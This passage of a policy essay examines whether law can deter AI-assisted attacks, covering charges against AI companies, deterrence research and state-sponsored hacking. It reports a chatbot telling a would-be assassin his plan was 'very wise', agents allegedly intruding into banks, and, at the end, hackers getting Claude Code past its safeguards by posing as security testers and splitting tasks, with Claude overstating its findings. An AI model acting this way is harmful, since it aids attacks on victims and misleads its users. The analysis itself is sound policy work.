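Other attackers have died, leaving prosecutors nobody to charge. MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* reported that Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to get around the laws on buying them. He shot himself before the blast.

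The clearest example of a chatbot influencing a criminal sentence is the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it answered, "That's very wise." Krook reports that the judge found this encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime. Chail received a nine-year sentence, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The chats proved his plan but also showed his vulnerability, so AI evidence doesn't always favour a longer sentence.

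None of these cases involved a biological weapon. They show that ordinary criminal law can deal with AI-assisted plots, but they do not show that prosecution deters such plots, because nobody counts the people who abandon them.

### Certainty and severity

The best evidence on deterrence comes from ordinary crime. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more effectively than the severity of the sentence. He noted that the evidence on certainty is almost entirely about arrest, rather than the charge and conviction that must follow before someone is punished.

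Some of the studies he reviewed isolate the effect of severity. In Florida, offenders faced much harsher punishment in adult courts once they turned 18, but their arrest rates barely fell. California's "three strikes" law had a larger effect. It threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third, and one study found about 20 percent fewer arrests in that group than among similar people with one such conviction. The law did deter crime, but the state had to threaten very long sentences and then pay for the prison places.

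Studies of policing are more encouraging. Putting more officers on the few streets with the most crime usually reduces it, and Nagin thinks this works mainly because a thief who sees an officer expects to fail or be caught on the spot.

A monitored chatbot can work in a similar way. Account records let investigators reconstruct a plan, and referrals let police make an arrest before the attack. Identity checks connect a flagged conversation to a named person, who can't simply open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. But monitoring only deters users who know about it. If they believe their chats are private, it only helps to catch them.

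Publicizing monitoring can also backfire, because a plotter can switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, where nobody else keeps a record. As an invented example, suppose that monitoring would catch 40 of every 100 plotters who used ordinary accounts. Stronger, well-advertised monitoring raises that to 60 in 100, but half of the plotters move to private models, where police catch only 10 in 100. The authorities would then catch 30 of the 50 who stayed and 5 of the 50 who left, or 35 instead of 40. The stronger system might still save more lives if some plotters gave up altogether or the private models were less helpful to them. A company therefore can't judge its referral policy only by how many users it catches.

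Nagin's findings also come mostly from robbery, burglary, drugs and similar offences. People who commit these crimes want to get away with them, but some mass killers do not.

### Extra punishment for using AI

If the severity of punishment matters less than its certainty, laws that lengthen sentences for using AI are unlikely to deter much. Italy's 2025 AI law added an aggravating factor for crimes in which an AI system served as an insidious means, obstructed the victim's or the public's defence, or made the consequences worse. A court can generally increase the sentence by up to a third. That could matter for fraud, but it would add little to the penalty for a massacre, which Italy already punishes with life imprisonment.

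American proposals have also focused on fraud. One House bill, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. In 2024, Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences when AI made a crime significantly more dangerous.

There is little room left to increase sentences for terrorism. The federal sentencing guidelines already raise the offence level by 12, to at least 32, and put even first offenders in the highest criminal history category. The recommended sentence therefore starts at 17 and a half years, unless the statute sets a lower maximum.

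Krook proposes a more useful measure, making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards with criminal intent. Police could then act before a suspect makes a purchase or chooses a target, when there is little to charge under American law. The intent requirement matters a great deal because security researchers bypass safeguards as part of their job, and GAO's investigators did so on behalf of Congress.

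### Treating the company as a criminal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026. Prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's chats to see whether ChatGPT had aided or abetted the shooting, and they subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes (Associated Press' *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026)). OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had not encouraged anything illegal.

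The inquiry faces a serious problem in proving intent. In Florida, an accomplice must want the crime to happen and do or say something meant to help it. American companies are usually guilty only through their employees, and nobody has claimed that an OpenAI employee wanted the shooting or even knew about it beforehand. ChatGPT's answers can't establish that intent, because the model is neither an employee nor a person. If a human friend had given the same answers while knowing Ikner's plan, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case.

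Uthmeier seems to recognise the difficulty. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, one of his questions about the company's executives was "What intentionality was there?" He could try charging manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require intent to kill. But prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI should have known its conduct was likely to cause death or serious injury, and that likelihood is hard to establish for one user among hundreds of millions.

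In September he proposed a new law instead. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that the law would make companies liable when their AI products take part in a crime, if the companies have "practical control" over design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in the state. Nobody had drafted a bill when he announced the proposal, and lawmakers won't consider one until March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

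Control is much easier to prove than intent, and there is precedent for basing criminal liability on it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to do so. He was fined only $250, and courts more readily accept crimes without intent when the punishment is small. Florida's plan would threaten a company with losing its business in the third-largest state. A rule based on control alone would also be unfair, because every popular chatbot will eventually help somebody commit a crime, which would make even careful developers criminals. A defence for companies with strong safeguards would fix that, although the result would look a lot like negligence law with a higher standard of proof.

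Fines and monitors don't guarantee better conduct. In 2017 a federal court put Pacific Gas & Electric, California's largest utility, on probation with an independent monitor after a fatal gas explosion. During the probation, its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, the legal maximum. Suspending an AI company's business in Florida is a stronger threat, but it would punish every customer there, and people elsewhere could still use the model.

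Uthmeier is also pursuing a civil route. In late September he asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). A civil case doesn't require proving criminal intent, and an order could take effect before another attack.

In November, Arizona announced a criminal investigation into a different kind of harm. 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, citing Reuters, reported that the state was looking at OpenAI and other companies over apparent intrusions into banks by uncontrolled agents. Intent is even harder to prove when no user asked for the crime, and the AI Agent Accountability Act is meant to close that gap.

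### British Columbia's request

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Canada to amend its Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes arising from their technology. When announcing the province's suit against OpenAI, she argued that a person who aids a crime or is criminally negligent can face prosecution, and that "there is no AI exemption" (Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that federal officials had not replied to her request by 25 September, and that she left any charges over Tumbler Ridge to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

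Her argument is right, but it doesn't explain why the code needs changing. One reason is that, under Canadian law, a person aids a crime only by acting for the purpose of aiding it. OpenAI's failure to call the police would therefore not count as aiding unless the company meant to help the attacker.

Criminal negligence is more promising. It requires a wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives, but no wish to harm them. Canada made it easier to convict organisations of such crimes in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 men. Prosecutors can combine the conduct of several employees and show that a responsible senior officer fell far below a reasonable standard of care. The allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled their safety team would fit this quite well. But a company can be convicted of failing to act only if the law already required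 it to act, and no Canadian statute clearly required OpenAI to report the shooter's account.

A reporting duty would fill that gap better than a general offence of AI-assisted crime. Sharma has also asked for one, and in June she criticised the federal Safe Social Media Act for lacking a national threshold for reporting credible threats. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, answered that OpenAI had a reporting protocol but had made "an egregious human error", as Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026) reported. Under a clear duty, prosecutors could use the company's records to show that employees had recognised a credible threat and failed to report it, without proving that anybody wanted the attack. Neither this duty nor Florida's law could support charges over the shootings that prompted them, because Canada and the United States both forbid retroactive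 criminal laws.

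## Attackers driven by ideology

Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, surrendered to the police and used his trial to publicise his beliefs. Other attackers expect to die. Separating the parts of the decision such people face helps show what could still stop them.

### A model of the decision

Suppose that an attacker goes ahead if

s × V > f × D + c

where

- s is the chance of success, as he estimates it;
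- V is how much he values success;
- f is the chance that he will be punished;
- D is how bad the punishment would feel to him;
- c is the effort and expense of the attack.

Becker's formula used the size of the sanction, but this one uses D because the same life sentence may be a disaster to one person and mean nothing to another. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between the two sides matters. In each case below, V is 100, f is 0.9 and c is 5.

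| Attacker | Expected gain (s × V) | Expected cost (f × D + c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears prison: s = 0.3, D = 50 | 30 | 50 | Stops |
| Ready to die: s = 0.3, D = 1 | 30 | 5.9 | Goes ahead |
| Ready to die, penalty doubled: s = 0.3, D = 2 | 30 | 6.8 | Goes ahead |
| Ready to die, strong safeguards: s = 0.01, D = 1 | 1 | 5.9 | Stops |

Doubling the penalty has no effect on an attacker who is ready to die, and even certain capture would raise his expected cost only to 6. But he will not attack if his chance of success falls below about 6 in 100. For someone like Breivik, who wants the trial, D may even be negative, so a higher chance of capture makes the attack slightly more attractive.

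Denial can also fail to deter. If an attacker values success at 10,000 (V) and has a 1 in 100 chance, he expects to gain 100 and goes ahead. If the safeguards stop him, he may try again.

Help from an AI model can raise s and lower c. Suppose a man working alone puts his chance of success at 3 in 100. He expects to gain 3 at a cost of 5.9, so he does nothing. If a chatbot's help raises his estimate to 10 in 100 and cuts the effort from 5 to 3, he expects to gain 10 at a cost of 3.9, and he goes ahead. If the model refuses to help, he still does nothing. Because he decides based on his own estimate, a chatbot that only flatters a hopeless plan can also prompt an attack, which would probably fail but could still hurt people.

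### Terrorist and other hijackers

Airline hijacking offers one of the few direct comparisons between terrorists and other criminals. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected records of 1,101 attempts worldwide and analysed 826 from before 1986. They classed 123 of these as terrorist because the hijackers used force or threats for a political, economic, religious or social goal. Most of the others wanted a ransom, a flight to Cuba, or asylum. They measured the time between attempts and tested whether new security measures and laws lengthened it.

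The biggest change came in January and February 1973. American airports installed metal detectors, the government required police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. The study's coefficients imply that the rate of new hijacking attempts then fell by about 63 percent for non-terrorists and 47 percent for terrorists. Only the fall for non-terrorists is statistically significant. The plausible range for terrorists is from a 76 percent fall to a 17 percent rise.

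Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings, but their data don't justify such a strong conclusion. They acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is weak, and it could easily be due to chance. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the new measures started, so the data could hardly show whether those measures deterred terrorists. We also can't tell which of the three changes mattered most, because they came within weeks of each other.

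In October 1970 Cuba made hijacking a crime, and the rate of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third. Dugan and colleagues treat this as a harsher punishment, but the law also lowered V, because many of these hijackers wanted to live in Cuba and a Cuban prison would have defeated the purpose of the trip. Terrorist hijackings did not fall significantly after the law.

Defining success is a problem for any study of this kind. Dugan and colleagues followed the Federal Aviation Administration, which counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reached their destination and were not immediately arrested or killed, a definition under which the September 11 attacks failed.

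Preventing one successful attack may also prevent later attempts. Holden (1986), reviewed by Dugan and colleagues, found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led on average to two more attempts, while failed ones had no such effect. Dugan and colleagues also found more hijacking attempts after a run of successes, though not among terrorists. If mass killers copy success in the same way, a safeguard that stops the first AI-assisted attack would also reduce later attempts.

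Rigorous research on counterterrorism is scarce. *Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a systematic review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations. Some of the measures evaluated failed or seemed to make matters worse. According to Public Safety Canada's summary, metal detectors reduced hijackings but may have led terrorists to commit other crimes, such as assassinations. The review is also old and doesn't cover airport measures introduced since 2001, according to the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website.

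### Backlash in Northern Ireland

Punishment can also produce more attackers, an effect researchers call backlash. The best-known test of it is *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009). The paper estimated how the risk of new attacks changed after each of six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992.

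Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Laura Dugan* summarises the results. Attacks became more likely after three of the measures:

- internment, the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects;
- a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and handing security to the local police;
- the shooting of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar.

Two others had no apparent effect. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops in 1972, was followed by fewer attacks.

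In the model, backlash raises V. Suppose the government doubles D from 1 to 2 for an attacker who is ready to die, and this angers him enough to raise V from 100 to 110. His expected cost rises by 0.9 but his expected gain rises by 3, so the harsher penalty makes him more willing to attack. It may also draw in people who would otherwise not have taken part.

Motorman fits the model too, although LaFree and colleagues treat it as support for deterrence in general. The troops moved into districts of Belfast and Londonderry that the IRA had controlled, which made attacks harder to organise. That is closer to denial than to punishment. But Northern Ireland had no comparison region, and Motorman came in the worst year of the conflict, when violence might have fallen anyway.

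Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) later studied Israeli policy towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004. Conciliatory acts were generally followed by fewer attacks, while repressive ones were followed by no change or slightly more. Governments may choose to be conciliatory when violence is already easing, so this doesn't prove that conciliation reduces attacks. But it is consistent with the Northern Ireland study's finding that harsher treatment doesn't reliably deter them.

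According to Insurance Journal, Gary LaFree concluded that authorities need to take backlash into account when they plan. For AI developers, backlash is probably a bigger concern with police referrals than with refusals, because a chatbot that declines to answer gives a movement little to be angry about. If a company reported thousands of innocent users because of their religion or politics, the effect might be more like that of internment, though nobody has studied this.

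### The case that terrorists can be deterred

After September 11, the Bush administration wrote in its national security strategy that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, list three reasons people gave for this view: terrorists are irrational, they are too committed to fear punishment, and retaliation is impossible because nobody can find them.

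They answered that terrorist groups generally choose tactics that serve their goals, even when individual members seem fanatical. Deterrence requires only that possible gains and losses influence the group enough. Governments can also find many terrorists when they spend enough on looking, and can often hurt a group's cause without finding its members, for instance by aiding its enemies.

The second reason is the hardest to answer, and Trager and Zagorcheva have two replies. One is that a large attack needs many people besides the one who carries it out. Leaders, financiers, organisers and people who provide shelter all have to cooperate, and some are much less committed. Suppose that a financier values success at 40, puts its chance at 0.3, and has the same costs of effort as before, which were 5. His expected benefit is 12. If prison feels as bad to him as losing 50, a 15 percent chance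 of it raises his expected cost to 12.5, so he does not fund the attack.

Early in a plot, the participants still have to arrange money, visas and training, so success is uncertain and s is low for all of them. A smaller penalty or a smaller chance of detection is then enough to deter them, which is why Trager and Zagorcheva advise governments to threaten punishment for preparation as well as for attacks.

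They also reply that a government can threaten the cause itself. They define deterrence as a threat combined with an offer, so the adversary must expect to be better off if he holds back. A group whose members would die for their homeland may still restrain itself to avoid losing that homeland.

Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines and had let foreign militants train in its camps. In 2000 the army captured its main base, but the group kept fighting. After 2001 the United States instead threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organisation and withhold $30 million earmarked for its region unless it cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah, an ally of al-Qaida. Meanwhile, peace talks offered the group a chance to get some of what it wanted. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected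 members of Jemaah Islamiah and al-Qaida, and it later gave the army intelligence on other militants.

Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the Abu Sayyaf Group. In 2002, about 1,300 American and 3,000 Philippine troops launched an operation against the group and killed several hundred members, but the leaders survived, the group moved to another island, and the bombings continued.

Later events partly support the first half of the comparison. The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014 and went on to lead a regional government. But its leaders' interest in peace did not restrain all of its members. In January 2015, 44 police commandos pursuing a Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker near MILF territory died in fighting that involved MILF members.

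In *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, Fisher (2007) accepts that deterrence may work in theory but argues that it would require policies that conflict with core American values. This moral objection is persuasive if governments threaten attackers' families or communities, an option that Trager and Zagorcheva mention but leave aside, partly because it could win the terrorists more support. The objection is much weaker against prosecuting people who willingly finance attacks.

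Trager and Zagorcheva also accept that deterrence can't work on a highly committed group whose goals are the exact opposite of the government's, because the government has nothing to offer it. They thought only parts of al-Qaida fit this description for the United States. Such a group may seem deterred while it saves its strength for a worse attack.

For AI misuse, the most important gap in their argument is the attacker who needs no group. He has no territory, no negotiators and perhaps no achievable demand. AI could make such attackers more capable by doing work that once required an accomplice. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs five specialists, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of refusing or going to the police. All five go along about 33 percent of the time. If a model can replace three of them, the other two go along 64 percent of the time. The developer then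 takes the place of those three specialists as someone the law might deter.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming and attracted thousands of followers, including many trained scientists. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek calls the group's biological weapons program the most extensive non-state one uncovered so far.

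Aum feared the law, but this did not make it peaceful. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was preparing a case against the cult, and his wife and baby son. The cult's 1994 nerve gas attack in the city of Matsumoto targeted judges who were about to rule on a dispute over its land. Aum wanted to keep its property and its legal status as a religion, which brought tax advantages and made officials reluctant to interfere. The state could have threatened both early on. The police found a cult badge in Sakamoto's flat but did not solve the murders for almost six years, so f must have looked very low to Aum's members.

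When pressure did come, it led Aum first to dispose of weapons and then to attack. After a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that investigators had found traces of nerve agent near the cult's compound, Aum destroyed much of its stock and disguised its plant as a shrine. In March its leaders learned that the police were about to raid them, and on 20 March members released nerve gas on Tokyo subway trains that converged on the district around police headquarters. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and the police raids began two days later.

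The attack might have been much larger if the police had left the cult alone for longer. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with former members of the weapons program, some of them on death row. They concluded that the police pursuit was remarkably lax, but that even occasional or expected enforcement badly disrupted the cult's work. However, the prospect of a raid gave Asahara a reason to attack at once, because he would soon lose his weapons whatever he did. Trager and Zagorcheva's point about offers applies here, since a threat can't restrain somebody who expects the punishment in any case. Police who discover such a group late should therefore move quickly and without warning.

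The men who released the gas planned to survive, and they had getaway drivers and an antidote. A real prospect of arrest in 1990, when the cult was starting its weapons work, might have deterred some of them, or at least some of the scientists who had joined for spiritual reasons. By 1995 they had seen dissenters killed and had committed crimes that already carried the death penalty, so one more murder added little to D. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

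Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult either, which suggests that it had a very large V, habitually overestimated s, or both. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the group's failures, despite its wealth, to unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership.

Experts disagree about how reassuring Aum Shinrikyo's record is. Milton Leitenberg, in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, stressed that the cult's biological program failed completely despite considerable time and money, and that governments had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argued that non-state groups can make chemical and biological agents. Both can be right, since the cult killed people with chemical weapons but not with biological ones.

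Neither writer had to consider an AI model that gives competent advice to everyone who asks. Such a model might have given Asahara's scientists a franker account of why their work was failing than they dared give him, though it would not have cured his fantasies. This is a reason to care about refusals even when users look incompetent.

The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins greatly feared exposure but expected to avoid it, so he had a high D and a low f. Better records of who did what, including what people ask AI models, could deter an attacker like that, though not a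 suicide bomber.

### Who still responds to penalties

Around almost every attacker there are people and organisations with more to lose than he has. How well a threat works on them depends on what they know and what they want:

- **Suppliers** usually want only the profit from a sale, so a modest penalty outweighs it. But Aum bought much of what it needed through front companies, and a seller who suspects nothing can't respond to a threat unless the law makes him check. Some suppliers are also believers. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, who was accused of sending chemicals to the Palm Springs bomber, shared his views, and a believer is nearly as hard to deter as the attacker.
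- **Financiers** are often less committed than fighters. Banks care about money and their licences. In 2014 a jury in Brooklyn found Arab Bank liable for supporting Hamas's attacks through payments that it had handled. An appeals court later overturned the verdict because of the jury instructions, but by then the bank had agreed to settle.
- **Hosts** provide territory, buildings or computers. The MILF gave up guests who endangered its own aims. A company that rents out computing power, or a website that distributes models with their safeguards removed, has much less attachment to a terrorist than the MILF had to its allies.
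- **AI developers** gain almost nothing from an attacker. If he pays $200 a month for a year, the company earns $2,400 from him and risks a judgment in the billions.

Developers should therefore be among the easiest parties to deter, provided they expect to be held responsible. They do not share the attacker's cause, and threatening them does not make him a martyr. They can also act while the plotter is still asking questions, the stage at which Trager and Zagorcheva think deterrence is easiest. A penalty for restoring a banned account without a proper review, or for ignoring a reviewer's warning, need not be enormous to outweigh the gain from one subscription, but it must also outweigh the much higher cost of checking every other customer.

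In 2013 Barclays told many of the firms through which Somalis abroad send money home that it would close their accounts, citing the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing. Almost none of the affected families had anything to do with terrorism, but each firm brought the bank little profit and a risk it could not measure. An AI developer liable for any terrorist among its users could likewise cut off whole countries. It would have less incentive to do so if it were liable only for failing to take specified steps, such as reporting a credible threat.

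## Attackers who work for states

In June 2017, officers of Russia's military intelligence service released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached. They were targeting Ukraine, but the program spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the property damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53.

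Russia has paid no compensation for the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Moscow almost eight months later, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. Merck's insurers refused its claim because they considered the attack an act of war, but New Jersey courts ruled against them.

Ordinary law works poorly against attackers who work for states. Their government protects them from arrest, and a foreign state is generally immune from lawsuits. The government can also use proxies, such as contractors, criminals or students, and deny any connection with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies. Two of the hackers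 were undergraduates. Their system collected military documents of the kind an intelligence service would want, but they concentrated their hands-on hacking on victims inside China. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not name an agency behind it.

### Tracing an attack

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. Investigators have to trace the attack from a computer to a person, then to an organisation, and finally to whoever gave the order. Technical clues help with the first steps, but the last usually takes an intercepted message or an informant, and governments don't like to reveal either. When the United States first charged Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, the law professor Jack Goldsmith pointed out that prosecutors could hardly prove the case at trial without exposing how America spies on China.

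AI makes it harder to tell whether a state is behind an attack. Investigators used to treat a large, skilful campaign as a sign that a state was involved, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal, because lone operators have sustained campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Stolen access keys also help attackers hide. One French-speaking activist ran his campaign on other people's keys for a month, so his requests to Claude blended in with those of the keys' owners.

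### Suing a foreign state

Unless an exception applies, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act prevents people from suing foreign governments in American courts and from seizing their property to satisfy a judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does Sovereign Immunity Protect Property Owned by State Sponsors of Terrorism?* (2016) stresses that these protections are separate, so a victim can win a case and still collect nothing.

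In 1996 Congress created an exception for states that the government designates as sponsors of terrorism. Victims can sue them over torture, extrajudicial killing, aircraft sabotage, hostage taking, or material support for any of these. As of November 2025, the list consisted of Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria, and had earlier included Libya, Iraq and Sudan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* (2025). Russia and China have never been on the list.

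The 2016 Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA) goes further by letting Americans sue any foreign state, designated or not, whose wrongful act helped to cause a terrorist attack on American soil, wherever its officials acted. Congress passed it over President Obama's veto, in response to a judge's 2015 dismissal of September 11 families' claims against Saudi Arabia. The judge had reasoned that Saudi Arabia's alleged wrongs did not take place entirely within the United States. JASTA requires physical injury or damage and excludes acts of war, so it would be little use to a company whose secrets a foreign service had stolen. It also bars claims based on an omission or "mere negligence". A government that carelessly let terrorists steal a pathogen from its laboratory would therefore be immune, while an AI developer whose carelessness helped the same terrorists might not be.

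In August 2025, almost nine years after JASTA and 24 years after the attacks, a federal judge refused to dismiss the families' claims against Saudi Arabia. The families had still collected nothing from the kingdom.

Most victims who collected from a state did so because the state wanted something in return. Libya agreed in 2003 to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, and tied the instalments to the lifting of sanctions. Sudan faced judgments of about $10.2 billion over al-Qaida's 1998 bombings of two American embassies, including punitive damages that the Supreme Court upheld in principle in 2020. It settled that year for about $335 million, which also covered other attacks, and the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Victims of Iraq were instead paid from Iraqi assets that the American government had frozen.

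For everyone else, Congress set up a fund in 2015. It has paid out more than $7 billion since 2017, but more than $102 billion remains outstanding, so victims have received roughly six cents of each dollar. Most of that money doesn't come from the guilty states either. The first deposit was $1.025 billion from the French bank BNP Paribas, which had broken American sanctions, and similar penalties still supply the fund. In effect, the law punishes companies within a court's reach for dealing with states beyond it, and holding AI developers liable follows the same logic. This gives banks a strong reason to avoid Iran but does very little to deter Iran from supporting terrorists.

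### Charges and sanctions against state hackers

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with hacking American companies. A commentary summarised in the Benton Institute's *The Chinese hacking indictments* called the charges pointless and dangerous, because other countries could now indict American military personnel for the same kind of work. By 2019 the department had brought 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals over state-linked hacking, according to a count in Lawfare.

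Hackers who work for states are rarely arrested. Nextgov's *Why pay attention to indictments of foreign hackers?* (2020) describes the case of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium arrested and extradited on charges of stealing aviation secrets. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, but two years later the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange. Proxies who live abroad are more exposed to arrest. Karim Baratov, a young man in Canada whom Russian intelligence officers paid to break into e-mail accounts, was sentenced to five years in an American prison, while the officers stayed in Russia.

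It is hard to tell whether the charges reduced hacking, because nobody can count undiscovered intrusions. The best evidence that American pressure worked comes from China between 2014 and 2016. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers. Shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, China arrested several hackers on a list that the Americans had supplied. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* describes the arrests as an obvious response to the threat of sanctions. The two presidents then agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye, which could detect only some of the intrusions, counted about 60 network compromises by China-based groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

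Some of that fall may have come from a change in who did the hacking. *Attribution by Indictment* cites a 2015 report that China was moving its commercial hacking from the army to a civilian agency, whose hackers may have been harder to spot. The fall also didn't last. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a 12-year hacking campaign that had continued through the agreement. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, judged the approach by whether it deterred China and concluded that it had failed. According to Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019), CrowdStrike, another security company, found in early 2019 that law enforcement had not deterred state-sponsored hackers anywhere.

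Defenders of the charges reply that they were never meant only to deter. Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, compared the 2014 charges with those against four Chinese officers over the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax, and argued that the later charges were aimed at audiences beyond China's leaders. An indictment can warn victims, support sanctions and show allies the evidence. These are good reasons to bring charges, but they don't answer the criticism, because a hacker who never leaves China still has almost nothing to fear. In 2015, by contrast, China had trade to lose and could protect it by giving up something less valuable.

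### Four ways to dissuade

The political scientist Joseph Nye thought that people expected too much of punishment because they had nuclear war in mind. A nuclear strategy has to prevent every attack. Deterring hackers is more like deterring crime, which states accept they can only reduce. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, set out four mechanisms:

- **Punishment** for a cyberattack need not be another cyberattack, and could be sanctions, charges or military force.
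- **Denial** can also work by making an attack too expensive to be worth trying.
- **Entanglement** means that the attacker depends on the victim and would hurt itself too. NotPetya, for instance, spread back into Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft.
- **Norms** make an attack costly to the attacker's reputation, or unthinkable to its own officials.

Nye argued that poor attribution hinders only the first of these. That is clearly true of denial, since defenses can stop attackers nobody has identified, and largely true of entanglement. But he seems to overstate how well norms work without attribution. Officials who have absorbed a taboo may respect it even in secret, but a government that cares only about its reputation can break a norm whenever it expects to escape blame. In 2015 Russia joined a United Nations consensus that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure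 in peacetime, and it released NotPetya two years later.

How well each mechanism works also depends on the state. Nye wrote in the Taipei Times (2019) that entanglement can change the calculations of a major state such as China but probably has little effect on North Korea. China therefore has strong reasons not to black out an American city, but they don't stop it from stealing data, which does much less harm to its own interests.

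Richard Harknett, who challenged Nye in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (2017), has argued that rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact, so a government should keep disrupting its rivals' operations instead of threatening to respond later. American military strategy has since moved toward this approach. AI companies do something similar when they find and ban state-linked accounts.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

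In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in only at a few points, such as to approve a break-in. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude claimed to have found didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

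Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It relied on its own investigation and did not publish its evidence or the technical indicators, such as server addresses, that would let other companies look for the same hackers. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the claims were bold and the evidence unverifiable, and other researchers doubted that the hackers had needed so little human help. The day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in all, often several per second.

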